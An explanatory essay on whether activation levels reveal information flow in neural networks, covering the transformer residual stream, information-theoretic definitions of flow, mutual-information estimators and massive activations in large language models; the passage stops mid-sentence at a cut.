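# Do activation levels show how information moves through a neural network?

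## Activations, snapshots and the difference between a level and a flow

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input. The network multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, which stay fixed after training. Most networks have layers, each of which computes new activations from those of earlier layers. A layer's activations form a vector, a list of numbers that one can also picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions.

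A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Training software computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to every weight, then slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The same calculation gives the gradient of an output with respect to an activation, which is the change in the output per unit of a very small change in that activation.

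A snapshot is a record of activations from ordinary runs of an unmodified network. The simplest measurement to take from it is a level, which is the size of an activation, either as a single value or as the length (the norm) of a vector. People who study how networks reach their answers usually also want to know how information gets from the input to the output, and through which components. Whether large activations mark that route depends on how the network combines its activations.

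### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. A stack of blocks then processes these vectors. Each block computes a further vector for every token and adds it to a running sum. That running sum, at each token position, is the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for a single block as

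H(i+1) = H(i) + F(i)(RMSNorm(H(i)))

H(i) is a table with one row per token, each row being the stream at that position when it reaches block i. F(i) is whatever block i computes. The first table, H(1), holds the embeddings. RMSNorm is the usual form of normalization, the rescaling of a vector to a standard size before a block reads it. For a row h with d entries and length ‖h‖,

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

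With two entries, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) becomes exactly the same thing. Multiplying a whole row of the stream by ten therefore makes no difference to what the next block receives, although the level of that row has gone up tenfold. (Real models also multiply each entry by a learned scale, which Sun and colleagues fold into the weights that follow.)

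In the Llama family of models, which Sun and colleagues take as their standard case, every layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Information moves between token positions in the attention block, which contains several heads working in parallel. At each token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that token and the ones before it. This produces attention weights that sum to one. The head uses them to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and a final matrix converts the result into a vector that the network can add to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the paper from the AI company Anthropic that set out the residual-stream view, describes the basic action of a head as moving information by reading from one token's stream and writing to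 another's. The paper also points out that which tokens a head reads from can be separated from what it copies from them.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the normalized vector into a larger set of intermediate values, typically three or four times the number of dimensions in the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. Researchers usually call these intermediate values the transformer's neurons. Each neuron has a fixed vector, a column of the final "down-projection" matrix, and its activation sets how much of that vector the block adds to the stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform features and retrieve facts.

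Applying the equation over and over gives

H(i+1) = H(1) + F(1)(RMSNorm(H(1))) + … + F(i)(RMSNorm(H(i)))

so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that all earlier blocks have written.

Some recent models use several parallel streams instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes such a model, which has four streams according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Learned matrices merge the streams into one vector as input to each block, spread the block's output back over the streams, and mix the streams with one another. One can still trace a block's output forward, but this requires following it through every later mixing step. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models.

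### What the running sum leaves out

A snapshot of the stream gives only a total, and different histories can produce the same total. If one entry is 6, one block may have written 6 while the others left it unchanged, or an early block may have written 10 and a later one −4.

Part of this is easy to repair by recording the stream before and after every block. Because the equation is exact, subtraction then gives each block's contribution. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) builds on the same fact, that the input to every component that reads from the stream is an exact sum of the outputs of identifiable components that write to it. But knowing which component wrote a vector does not show where the information in it came from, because the component computed it nonlinearly from everything in the stream at that point, including what other blocks had put there. It also does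 not show whether anything later uses that information.

A block reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, which responds to some directions in the space and ignores others, so the block can use only part of what the stream contains. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, whereas a single attention head often works with 64 or 128. As Elhage and colleagues observe, two heads can easily write to separate subspaces (separate sets of directions) and never interact. A component could even write a very long vector in a direction that no later block reads. Its only effect would be to make normalization divide the rest of the stream by a larger number.

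To express how well a later layer reads an earlier one, Elhage and colleagues multiply the later layer's input matrix by the earlier layer's output matrix and call the product "virtual weights". Wang turns this into a score for any pair of components. With W for the writer's output matrix and R for the reader's input matrix,

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and if the two components had random orientations, C² would average 1/d, with d again the width of the stream. Wang computed it for seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, and found that 70–89% of pairs of attention heads lie far from the chance level. Some pairs align strongly and others avoid each other. No input goes into this calculation, and Wang is careful about what follows: the map charts the channels that the weights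 permit, which is different from the traffic that passes on a particular sentence. A snapshot has the opposite gap. It holds the values that were present on that sentence and lacks the weights that decide which later blocks respond to them.

The timing of a snapshot also matters. Once a block has added something to the stream, it persists until another block deletes it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in small models, including neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They suspected that the cause was limited space in the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A later LessWrong post, *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, documents specific components that write information to the stream and others that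 remove it after the early layers have used it. A snapshot from a late layer would show no trace of that information, even though it travelled through the network. Conversely, a vector may sit in the stream for many layers without any block reading it.

### Two meanings of "information flow"

The phrase "information flow" covers two different ideas, and people who argue about whether a measurement shows flow may mean different things by it. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) separate the two ideas in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*. They write mainly for neuroscientists but intend the theory for artificial networks as well.

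"Flow" can mean the movement of information about a specified variable, called the message. In an experiment on how the brain recognizes hand tools, for example, the message is the tool's identity. One hypothesis is that this information passes from the visual cortex to the motor cortex before it reaches the area that recognizes objects. The rival hypothesis is that it reaches the recognition area first and the motor cortex afterwards. "Flow" can also mean influence in the abstract, where one area "drives" another by sending it a signal, whatever that signal is about.

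Granger causality is a common statistical measure of influence, based on whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. In earlier work on certain communication networks with feedback, Venkatesh and colleagues showed that the stronger Granger influence can run in the opposite direction to the message, even with ideal measurements. More data would not fix this, because the measure is calculated without reference to the message.

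Their own framework uses the first meaning. They model a system as nodes that send values to one another at discrete time steps. A node that holds a value in memory counts as sending it to itself, and a connection that carries information about the message at one step may carry none at the next. (In a transformer, the H(i) term that passes unchanged into the next sum serves as memory.) Their formal definition uses only recorded values, without deliberate changes to the system.

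Papers on neural networks often use "information flow" more loosely. Barez and colleagues define a circuit, the standard unit of explanation in this field, as a set of components joined by connections that represent "information flow or transformation". This could mean that information about a chosen variable passes from one part of the network to another, or more broadly that one part influences another. It is clearer to use "information flow" only for the first meaning and to call the broader relation influence.

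### A two-unit example

Take a network whose last step combines two units, A and B:

Output = 0.01A + 5B

and run it on two inputs.

| | A | B | A's contribution (0.01A) | B's contribution (5B) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 100 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A's level is 500 times B's on the first input and 125 times B's on the second. But the output rises by 3 between the two inputs, and all of that rise comes through B. A takes the same value both times, so it carries no information about which of the two inputs the network received.

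A still adds 1 to the output on each input, so forcing it to zero would lower the output by 1. It therefore influences the output while passing on no information about the chosen variable, which is the distinction Venkatesh and colleagues draw. A matters when its value is compared with zero, but not when it is compared with its value on the other input.

Gradients alone do not show what passed through a unit either. The gradient of the output is 0.01 with respect to A and 5 with respect to B, so the output is more sensitive to B. But both gradients would be unchanged if B had stayed at 0.2 on both inputs, and then nothing would have passed through B. In a formula this simple, multiplying each gradient by the change in its unit gives the right answer (0 for A and 3 for B). In a real network, many nonlinear steps separate a unit from the output, so the product is only an estimate.

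Those later steps can also cancel what an earlier one did. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into thousands of simple pieces and used two definitions of what it means for a piece to be "active". One is local and measures how strongly the current activations interact with the piece. The other, causal importance, is whether the model needs the piece to produce its output on that input. A piece can score high on the local measure and low on causal importance because other parts of the network later suppress its effect. They expect more interactions in general than causally important ones.

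### Why researchers care about the difference

Researchers use readings of this kind to help choose what to inspect, edit or monitor inside a model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searches for "entity cells", single neurons that stand for a particular person or thing. It ranks neurons higher when they activate strongly and consistently across prompts about the entity. The ranking only supplies candidates, which the researchers then test by setting a neuron's activation by hand, or reversing its sign, and observing what the model does.

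Activation levels can also help researchers choose which neurons to change. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) selects a set of neurons and tunes them to improve the safety of models that handle both text and images. Its selection score multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of the down-projection column that the neuron writes, on the grounds that activation alone shows how strongly a neuron responds but not how much it affects what comes next. In the two-unit example, this score would have been 1 for both A and B on the first input, and higher for B on the second. The score improves on the raw level, but it still measures the size of what a neuron writes and doesn't account for which later blocks read it. The case for the chosen neurons therefore rests more on the experiments in which the researchers switched them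 off.

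## Defining and measuring information flow from recorded activations

In the two-unit example, A had a much higher activation level than B, but only B's level differed between the two inputs. Information theory can quantify this contrast by measuring, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and researchers can estimate this from a snapshot. Measuring flow involves two more tasks, both harder than they look. Researchers must define what it means for information to pass along a particular connection, and then estimate the quantities in that definition from a limited number of recordings.

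### Mutual information

The entropy of a variable M, written H(M), measures how uncertain its value is before one observes anything else. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among 4,096 equally likely inputs has an entropy of 12 bits, because 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12. The mutual information between M and an activation X is the average amount by which observing X reduces the uncertainty about M:

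I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M | X)

The mutual information between M and X is zero exactly when they are independent. Suppose the two inputs in the earlier example are equally likely and M is the identity of the input. B's activation identifies the input, so B carries 1 bit of information about M, while A carries 0 bits.

One-to-one transformations leave mutual information unchanged, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. If B took the values 0.002 and 0.008 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, its level would fall a hundredfold, but it would still carry 1 bit. This makes mutual information a better candidate than level for measuring flow, but it also means that it doesn't show whether later layers can use such a small difference.

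Conditional mutual information, I(M; X | W), is what X adds about M once W is known. The two kinds fit together through the chain rule:

I(M; X and W together) = I(M; W) + I(M; X | W)

### Defining flow on a single connection

Venkatesh and colleagues represent their system as a graph of nodes connected by edges, and copy the graph once for every time step. Edges then run only from one step to the next, so a loop becomes a path forward in time. In a layered artificial network, the layers take the place of the time steps. Each edge carries a transmission, which is a random variable because it differs from one run to the next. The message M enters only at time 0. After that, each node computes what it sends from what it has received and its own random noise, which is independent of the message.

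They then require any definition of flow to satisfy what they call the Broken Telephone property. If no edge carries flow about M at some time step, then no edge may carry flow about M at any later step. The edges include those that represent a node's memory, so the property also accounts for information about M stored in a node.

The simplest definition of information flow fails in a three-node network. It counts an edge as carrying flow whenever its transmission has positive mutual information with M. In this network, node A holds M, a random bit. Node C generates an independent random bit, Z, and sends it to A. Node A then sends B the value M XOR Z, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Node C also sends Z to B.

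| M | Z | A sends B (M XOR Z) | C sends B (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four rows are equally likely. Whether A sends a 0 or a 1, M is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A's edge therefore carries 0 bits about M, and so does C's. But B can recover M exactly by XORing the two values it receives, so the two edges together carry 1 bit. Under the simple definition, flow about M would vanish from every edge at this step and reappear when B transmits the answer. Information that exists only in a combination of variables is called synergy. Venkatesh and colleagues note that such arrangements are common in cryptography, where they stop an eavesdropper on one line from reading the message, and in efficient communication networks.

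One repair is to count an edge as carrying information about M if its transmission depends on M, either by itself or given the value on one other edge. This works for the example above because Z and A's transmission together determine M. It fails when A mixes in two random bits, Z1 and Z2. The three edges into B then carry Z1, Z2 and M XOR Z1 XOR Z2, and B needs all three to recover M. Any two of these values together are independent of M, so checking one other edge never reveals the dependence.

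Conditioning on all the other edges at once also fails, but because transmissions can be duplicated. Suppose B also receives a copy of M XOR Z through a fourth node, and C keeps Z in memory while sending it to B. Every transmission now has an exact duplicate elsewhere, so once all the other edges are known, the remaining one adds nothing and its conditional mutual information with M is zero. Every edge fails the test, even though together the edges carry the whole message.

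The definition that Venkatesh and colleagues settle on allows any selection of other edges. An edge E carries information flow about M at time t if

I(M; X(E) | X(S)) > 0 for at least one set S of other edges at time t

where X(E) is the transmission on E and X(S) stands for the transmissions on the edges in S. The set may be empty, which covers edges that depend on M by themselves. In the example with duplicates, one chooses a set that contains Z and leaves out the second copy of M XOR Z.

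This definition has the Broken Telephone property. By the chain rule, the information that all edges at time t jointly carry about M is a sum of terms, each being the information that one edge adds to a set of others. If no edge carries flow, every term is zero, so the edges jointly carry nothing about M. Everything sent at the next step is a function of these transmissions and of fresh noise that is independent of M. By the data processing inequality, processing cannot create information about M that the inputs lack, so information about M cannot reappear later.

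### Paths, orphans and the number of subsets

With this definition, Venkatesh and colleagues prove that if a node's output depends on M, an unbroken path of edges with flow leads from the input to that node. They argue that measures based on Granger causality lack this guarantee, which someone tracing a route through a network would want.

Because of this guarantee, C's edge to B in the XOR example counts as carrying flow about M, even though C never received anything about M and generated Z at random. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan because flow leaves it but none enters. They defend this result by arguing that M XOR Z and Z are statistically identical. Each is a fair coin toss independent of M, and the two together reveal M. Any measure that uses only the recorded transmissions at that step must therefore treat both edges alike. Flipping M while holding Z fixed would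 distinguish them, since A's transmission would change and C's would not, but that is an intervention, which the framework excludes.

Flow in this sense is also not conserved, so the total flow into a node may not equal the total flow out. Flow can start at an orphan, end at a node that discards it, or double when a node sends out two copies.

Applying the definition takes a lot of computation because of the clause "at least one set". With 20 edges at a time step, each edge has 19 others, which form 2^19 = 524,288 subsets. Showing that a single edge carries no flow means checking all of them, and checking all 20 edges could take more than ten million tests. Even five fully connected nodes with memory have 25 edges. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that edges without flow can be left out of the subsets, but this saves work only if those edges are already known. Each test is also difficult when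 the transmissions are continuous and the subset is large.

The framework also assumes that the investigator observes every transmission, without measurement error, over many independent runs. These conditions are hard to meet in a brain but much easier to meet in an artificial network, because software can record every activation exactly and run the network as often as needed.

### Does measured flow predict the effect of removing a connection?

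Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapted the definition to trained networks and compared it with what happens when one removes connections. In an ordinary feedforward network, all connections leaving a neuron carry the same activation multiplied by different weights. Rescaling does not affect mutual information, so these connections all carry the same information. The team therefore measured flow at neurons, taking the largest value over all possible sets:

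F(V) = maximum over S of I(M; X(V) | X(S))

Here V is a neuron, X(V) is its activation, and S is any set of neurons in the same layer. To tell a neuron's outgoing connections apart, they multiplied by the size of the weight:

F(E) = |w(E)| × F(V)

They describe this weighting as a heuristic, based on the idea that a connection with a larger weight has more influence on the neuron it feeds. The result therefore mixes the two meanings of "flow", with the information taken from the recordings and the influence from the weights.

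They also give two counterexamples showing that no version of the measure could predict the effects of interventions in every case. In one, a neuron's activation is strongly related to the message, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Its measured flow can be arbitrarily large, yet removing the neuron changes nothing. Weighting by |w| would correct this case, but not one in which a neuron feeds its information into a second neuron whose outgoing weights are zero.

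The other counterexample is a gate. One neuron carries M, which is 0 or 1, and another carries W, which is independent of M and equally likely to be 0 or −2. A neuron in the next layer adds the two and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2, so it carries about 0.31 bits about M. Removing the W neuron fixes W at 0, which raises the figure to 1 bit because the output then always equals M. Yet under the definition, the W neuron has no flow about M, whichever other neurons one takes into account. An attention weight can act similarly in a transformer, since it determines how much of a value vector gets through.

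Because theory gives no guarantee, the team trained small classifiers on deliberately biased data and tracked two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute such as sex. They call the flow of the first "accuracy flow" and the flow of the second "bias flow." They measured bias at the output by how well one can guess the protected attribute from the network's answer.

To estimate mutual information, they trained a separate classifier to predict the message from the activations. (Such a classifier is usually called a probe.) If the message takes two equally likely values and the classifier is right a fraction a of the time on new examples, then

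I(M; X) ≥ 1 − h(a)

where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. An accuracy of 50% guarantees nothing, and an accuracy of 90% guarantees at least 0.53 bits. Conditional mutual information then comes from the chain rule, as the difference between two such figures. A difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound, however, and it sometimes came out negative, in which case they set it to zero.

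The networks were tiny. One had three inputs and a single hidden layer of three neurons. The team trained it separately on synthetic data and on 1994 US census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A larger census network had five inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. The deepest network had five hidden layers of six neurons and sorted handwritten MNIST digits into two groups (4 and 9 against 5 and 8), with odd or even as the protected attribute. For this network, the team used a faster estimate based on correlations. The team trained 100 copies of each network from different random starting weights.

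They then pruned one connection at a time, setting its weight to zero, and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and bias. The table gives the correlations between the connections' measured flow and these changes. A negative correlation means that pruning connections with more flow caused larger drops in accuracy or bias, as expected of a useful measure.

| Network | Accuracy flow, first to last layer | Bias flow, first to last layer |
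|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, one hidden layer | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| MNIST, five hidden layers | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

The relationship is clear in the earlier layers of the census networks, where a correlation of −0.77 accounts for about 59% of the variation in pruning effects. It is weak in the last layer of every network, which the team attributes to redundancy at the output. Two output neurons encode a single yes-or-no answer, so cutting one connection affects only one of them. In the MNIST network, where the figures start with the connections leaving the first hidden layer, the relationship is weak everywhere. The best correlation there, −0.19, accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and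 by the last layer the sign has reversed. The team suggests that no single connection matters much in a network of that size, which had only 30 hidden neurons. If so, the relationship should be even weaker in larger networks.

Pruning several connections or neurons together gave better results. On the synthetic data, gradually weakening those with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Using the opposite ratio raised bias and lowered accuracy. On the smaller census network, random pruning gave results between those of the two ratios. These comparisons do not separate the contribution of the information estimate from that of the weights, which also enter the score for connections. But the score for whole neurons uses no outgoing weights, and on the census data pruning by that score did better than pruning individual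 connections. The information estimate therefore accounted for at least some of the effect.

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that their measure of information flow can suggest where to intervene in a network, which is fair. The measure predicted the effects of each intervention moderately well in networks with a handful of neurons, but poorly in the network most like a deep network.

### Why a deterministic layer loses nothing

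Other researchers have measured the information in whole layers instead of single connections. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated each layer's mutual information with the input and with the correct label throughout the training of a small network. They reported a quick rise in information about the label, followed by a long decline in information about the input. They interpreted the decline as "compression", in which the network discards irrelevant detail, and linked it to good performance on new examples.

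*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that the true mutual information could not have declined. The network was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. It also used the tanh function, which is strictly monotone, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. For example, tanh(10) and tanh(11) are both almost exactly 1, but they differ from the ninth decimal place on. For all but a vanishingly small set of possible weights, two different inputs therefore produce different activations at every layer, so an exact record of the activations identifies the input.

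The experiment used 4,096 equally likely inputs. Identifying one of them takes 12 bits, so the mutual information between the input and any layer was 12 bits throughout training. Even the hidden layer with only three neurons carried all 12 bits, in small decimal differences between its activations. If the inputs are continuous instead, the mutual information is infinite, because an exact real number can encode unlimited detail. In both cases the value does not depend on the weights, so it does not show what the network has learned. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report similar problems for networks that use ReLU, the common function that replaces negative values with zero.

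Choosing a simpler message, such as the class label, only partly avoids this problem. In the literature review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) points out that mutual information with a class label is always finite because there are only so many labels. But if we treat the recorded dataset as the complete set of possible inputs, every layer has exactly as much information about the label as the input does, because activations that identify the input also identify its label. This is true even of layers that do nothing with that information.

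The pruning study avoided this problem by testing its classifiers on examples they had not seen in training. Recognizing individual inputs by their last decimal places doesn't help with new examples, so the accuracy reflects regularities that carry over to them. However, the result depends on the kind of classifier. A linear one did very poorly on the synthetic data, where the label depends nonlinearly on the features, so the team had to use a more flexible one.

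### What binning measures instead

If the true mutual information was constant, something else must have produced the curves Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby published in 2017. They divided each neuron's range into 30 equal intervals, or bins, and recorded only which bin each activation fell into, discarding any differences within a bin. In a deterministic network, the mutual information between the input and the binned activations equals the entropy of the binned activations, so it depends only on how the inputs spread across combinations of bins. If all 4,096 inputs land in different combinations, the result is 12 bits. If they split equally between two combinations, it is 1 bit, and if they all share one, it is 0.

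Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the binned estimate measures clustering, which they consider the phenomenon worth studying. During training, the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together until many of them shared a bin, which lowered the estimate. But no information about the input was lost in the mathematical sense, and a later layer with enough precision could still have distinguished the inputs.

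The result also depends on bin size. With small enough bins, the curves for all layers flatten out at 12 bits. Geiger adds that shrinking all activations has the same effect as enlarging the bins. Making a layer's activations ten times smaller and the next layer's weights ten times larger would leave the network's output unchanged but could sharply lower an estimate that uses fixed bins. Binning therefore brings back the dependence on activation level that mutual information was supposed to remove.

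This helps to explain why several teams reported compression with tanh and none with ReLU. Tanh activations stay between −1 and 1 and tend to cluster near these limits during training, so more inputs share a bin and the estimate falls. ReLU activations have no upper limit and often grow during training, so they spread over more bins and the estimate rises. In a review, Geiger attributes much of the disagreement to the range and clustering of the activations, and warns that plots made with different estimators are not directly comparable even when their axes have the same labels.

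Binned estimates can violate the data processing inequality, which implies that a later layer in a deterministic feedforward network cannot have more information about the input than an earlier one. In a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons, researchers found that the estimate was higher for the fourth hidden layer than for the third throughout training. The fourth layer has twelve neurons and the third has only two, so the fourth has far more combinations of bins to spread the inputs over.

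The opposite problem arises in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues applied binning to an MNIST image classifier with only two bins per neuron, one for negative values and one for positive. Nearly every image still produced its own combination of bins at every layer throughout training, so the binned entropy of whole layers stayed near its maximum. The distances between images of the same class showed that clustering was taking place, but the binned entropy did not reflect this.

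### Building noise into the network

Goldfeld and colleagues instead propose making the network itself slightly random. They add a small random number, drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. This noise masks tiny differences in the outputs before they reach the next layer. The mutual information between the input and a layer is then finite, depends on the weights, and can actually fall during training. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable at that noise level.

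Their smallest example is a single tanh neuron with four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. At the start, all four produce the same output. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and if all four were fully distinguishable, the neuron would carry 2 bits. Further growth pushes the three outputs of the first class together against the lower limit of tanh, and the mutual information drops in two steps. When the three have merged completely, about 0.81 bits remain, which is the information about the class.

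With more noise, the same neuron's three outputs are never distinguishable, so their merging does not lower the mutual information, which only rises as the two classes separate. The noise level therefore affects the result much as the bin size does. However, this noise is part of the network, and later layers have to work with the blurred values. Adding noise to the recordings of a deterministic network lacks this justification, because it only sets the resolution of the measurement.

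Adding a small amount of noise need not harm the network. The ordinary classifier made about 50 errors on the MNIST validation images. The noisy version made about 50 errors at a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and 2,200 at 0.5. At the low noise levels, its internal activations also stayed similar to those of the ordinary network. But the measurements describe the noisy network, so applying them to the original relies on that similarity.

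Adding noise made it possible to test the claim about compression. In a noisy version of the 2017 network, information about the input fell in some layers as clustering increased. But a version trained to keep its weights close to orthonormal, which stopped the neurons from reaching the limits of tanh, showed almost no compression and did slightly better on test data (98% accuracy against 97%). In a review of about twenty studies, Geiger likewise found the evidence against a causal link between compression and good performance more convincing than the evidence for one.

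The larger obstacle is the amount of data. Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate the entropies well grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Their own network had at most ten neurons in a hidden layer, yet by their theorem they needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error within 10% of the range of their plot. They used 4 million after finding that more did not change the results. The residual stream of even a small language model is far too wide for this method.

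### Recent estimators and what they assume

Newer methods aim to make better use of limited data. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate mutual information directly from samples, using 625,000 artificial distributions for which they knew the correct answer. The network also gives a range of plausible values, which they found more reliable than the usual confidence intervals calculated by resampling. Using it on activations assumes that they behave like the artificial distributions, because a trained estimator can be trusted only on data that resemble its training examples.

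*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) offers a checking procedure that works with many estimators. The procedure stops training early to prevent overfitting, repeats the calculation on smaller subsets of the data to see whether the estimate drifts with sample size, and attaches a confidence interval. Such drift is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. The paper notes that these checks are not yet common. They depend on the trend across the available sample sizes continuing at larger ones.

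*NMINE* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate a normalized form of mutual information between continuous variables. In its main tests, which used Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions, this estimate was more accurate than that of an older method based on distances between neighbouring points. The paper leaves largely to future work the nonlinear and non-Gaussian relationships that one would expect between the layers of a neural network.

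All three address the problem of having too few samples. None of them helps when the quantity itself is infinite or constant, because a more accurate estimator would only converge on that uninformative value sooner. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) likewise states that plots of whole-layer information generally require a further choice, such as bins, added noise or a particular family of estimators, to give finite values.

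Networks whose activations can take only two values do not need that choice, because their mutual information is already finite. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studies this case, where the difficulty is having too few samples. A layer of d such neurons has 2^d possible states, and the standard estimate counts how often each one occurs. With 1,000 samples, the estimated entropy begins to fall short of the true value at about eight neurons. The estimate cannot exceed log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, however wide the layer is.

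## Massive activations and how normalization treats them

In most large language models, a handful of entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. If activation levels showed where information flows, these entries would be the busiest places in the network. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls them massive activations and loosely defines them as values with a size above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the stream at that depth. In LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. For a short sentence, the stream at one layer held about 40,000 values, and at most four were massive.

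Massive activations appear in a few fixed dimensions and at particular tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token, whatever it is. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". Which dimensions they occupy seems to depend on chance during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no two shared any of the three dimensions with the largest activations.

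### From an early block to a late one

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (a different Sun from the one cited earlier) followed massive activations through models from the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the stream. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, this happens at block 4. The values persist because the stream is a running sum, and the blocks in between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected dimensions. Block 62 of Llama 2 7B then writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the stream to its normal range. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes the massive activations and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

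A snapshot at block 40 of Llama 2 7B would therefore show an enormous value that no nearby block had written, but one taken after block 62 would show nothing unusual.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar result in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. They traced massive activations to a single layer in each of several models, and found that residual connections carry them to later layers. But some models behave differently. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that the largest activation rises in several steps across the middle layers of Falcon-2-11B and spikes at the last layer of Gemma-7B.

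### How a feed-forward block writes such a large value

The feed-forward block in a Llama model multiplies its normalized input h by two weight matrices, which gives two lists of numbers. It passes one list through SiLU, a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero. It then multiplies the result by the other list, entry by entry, and uses the down-projection matrix to form weighted sums of the products.

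At tokens that develop massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes very little in the blocks that write or cancel them. Each output entry is then a sum of products of two linear functions of h, so it is quadratic in h. In the affected dimensions, one direction dominates this quadratic function, and the output is approximately

λ × (s · h)²

where s is a vector of length 1 and λ is a number, both fixed by the weights. The product s · h equals ‖h‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. RMSNorm has already given h a length of √d, so the output becomes

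λ × d × cos²θ

(The next line of the paper has √d cos θ here, which appears to have lost the square.)

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a token whose normalized vector points exactly along s produces an output of 4,096λ. For a vector pointing in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/4,096, so the output averages λ. Since all normalized vectors have the same length, the same weights can produce a value thousands of times larger at one token than at another solely because the vectors point in different directions.

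The affected dimensions share nearly the same direction s but have different values of λ, which explains why massive activations appear together and in nearly fixed proportions. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler trigger, in which a single entry of the block's input, at a position fixed for each model, produces massive activations when it is large enough (or, in some models, small enough). They also derive a quadratic formula for the output. The two accounts would agree if s lay mostly along that entry's dimension.

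The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Each attention block therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt, and the early blocks move it towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of the 32,000 developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks behave like first tokens because, in many early-layer heads, they attend mainly to themselves. A massive activation therefore carries some information about a token's position or its role as punctuation, but almost none about which word came first.

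This type of feed-forward block makes large values easy to produce, but a model can produce them without it. When the team trained a model with only attention blocks, the largest activation still reached 637, building up gradually over many layers.

### What normalization does to the vector

Suppose that a vector in 4,096 dimensions has one entry of 3,000 and that all the others have size 1. Its length is

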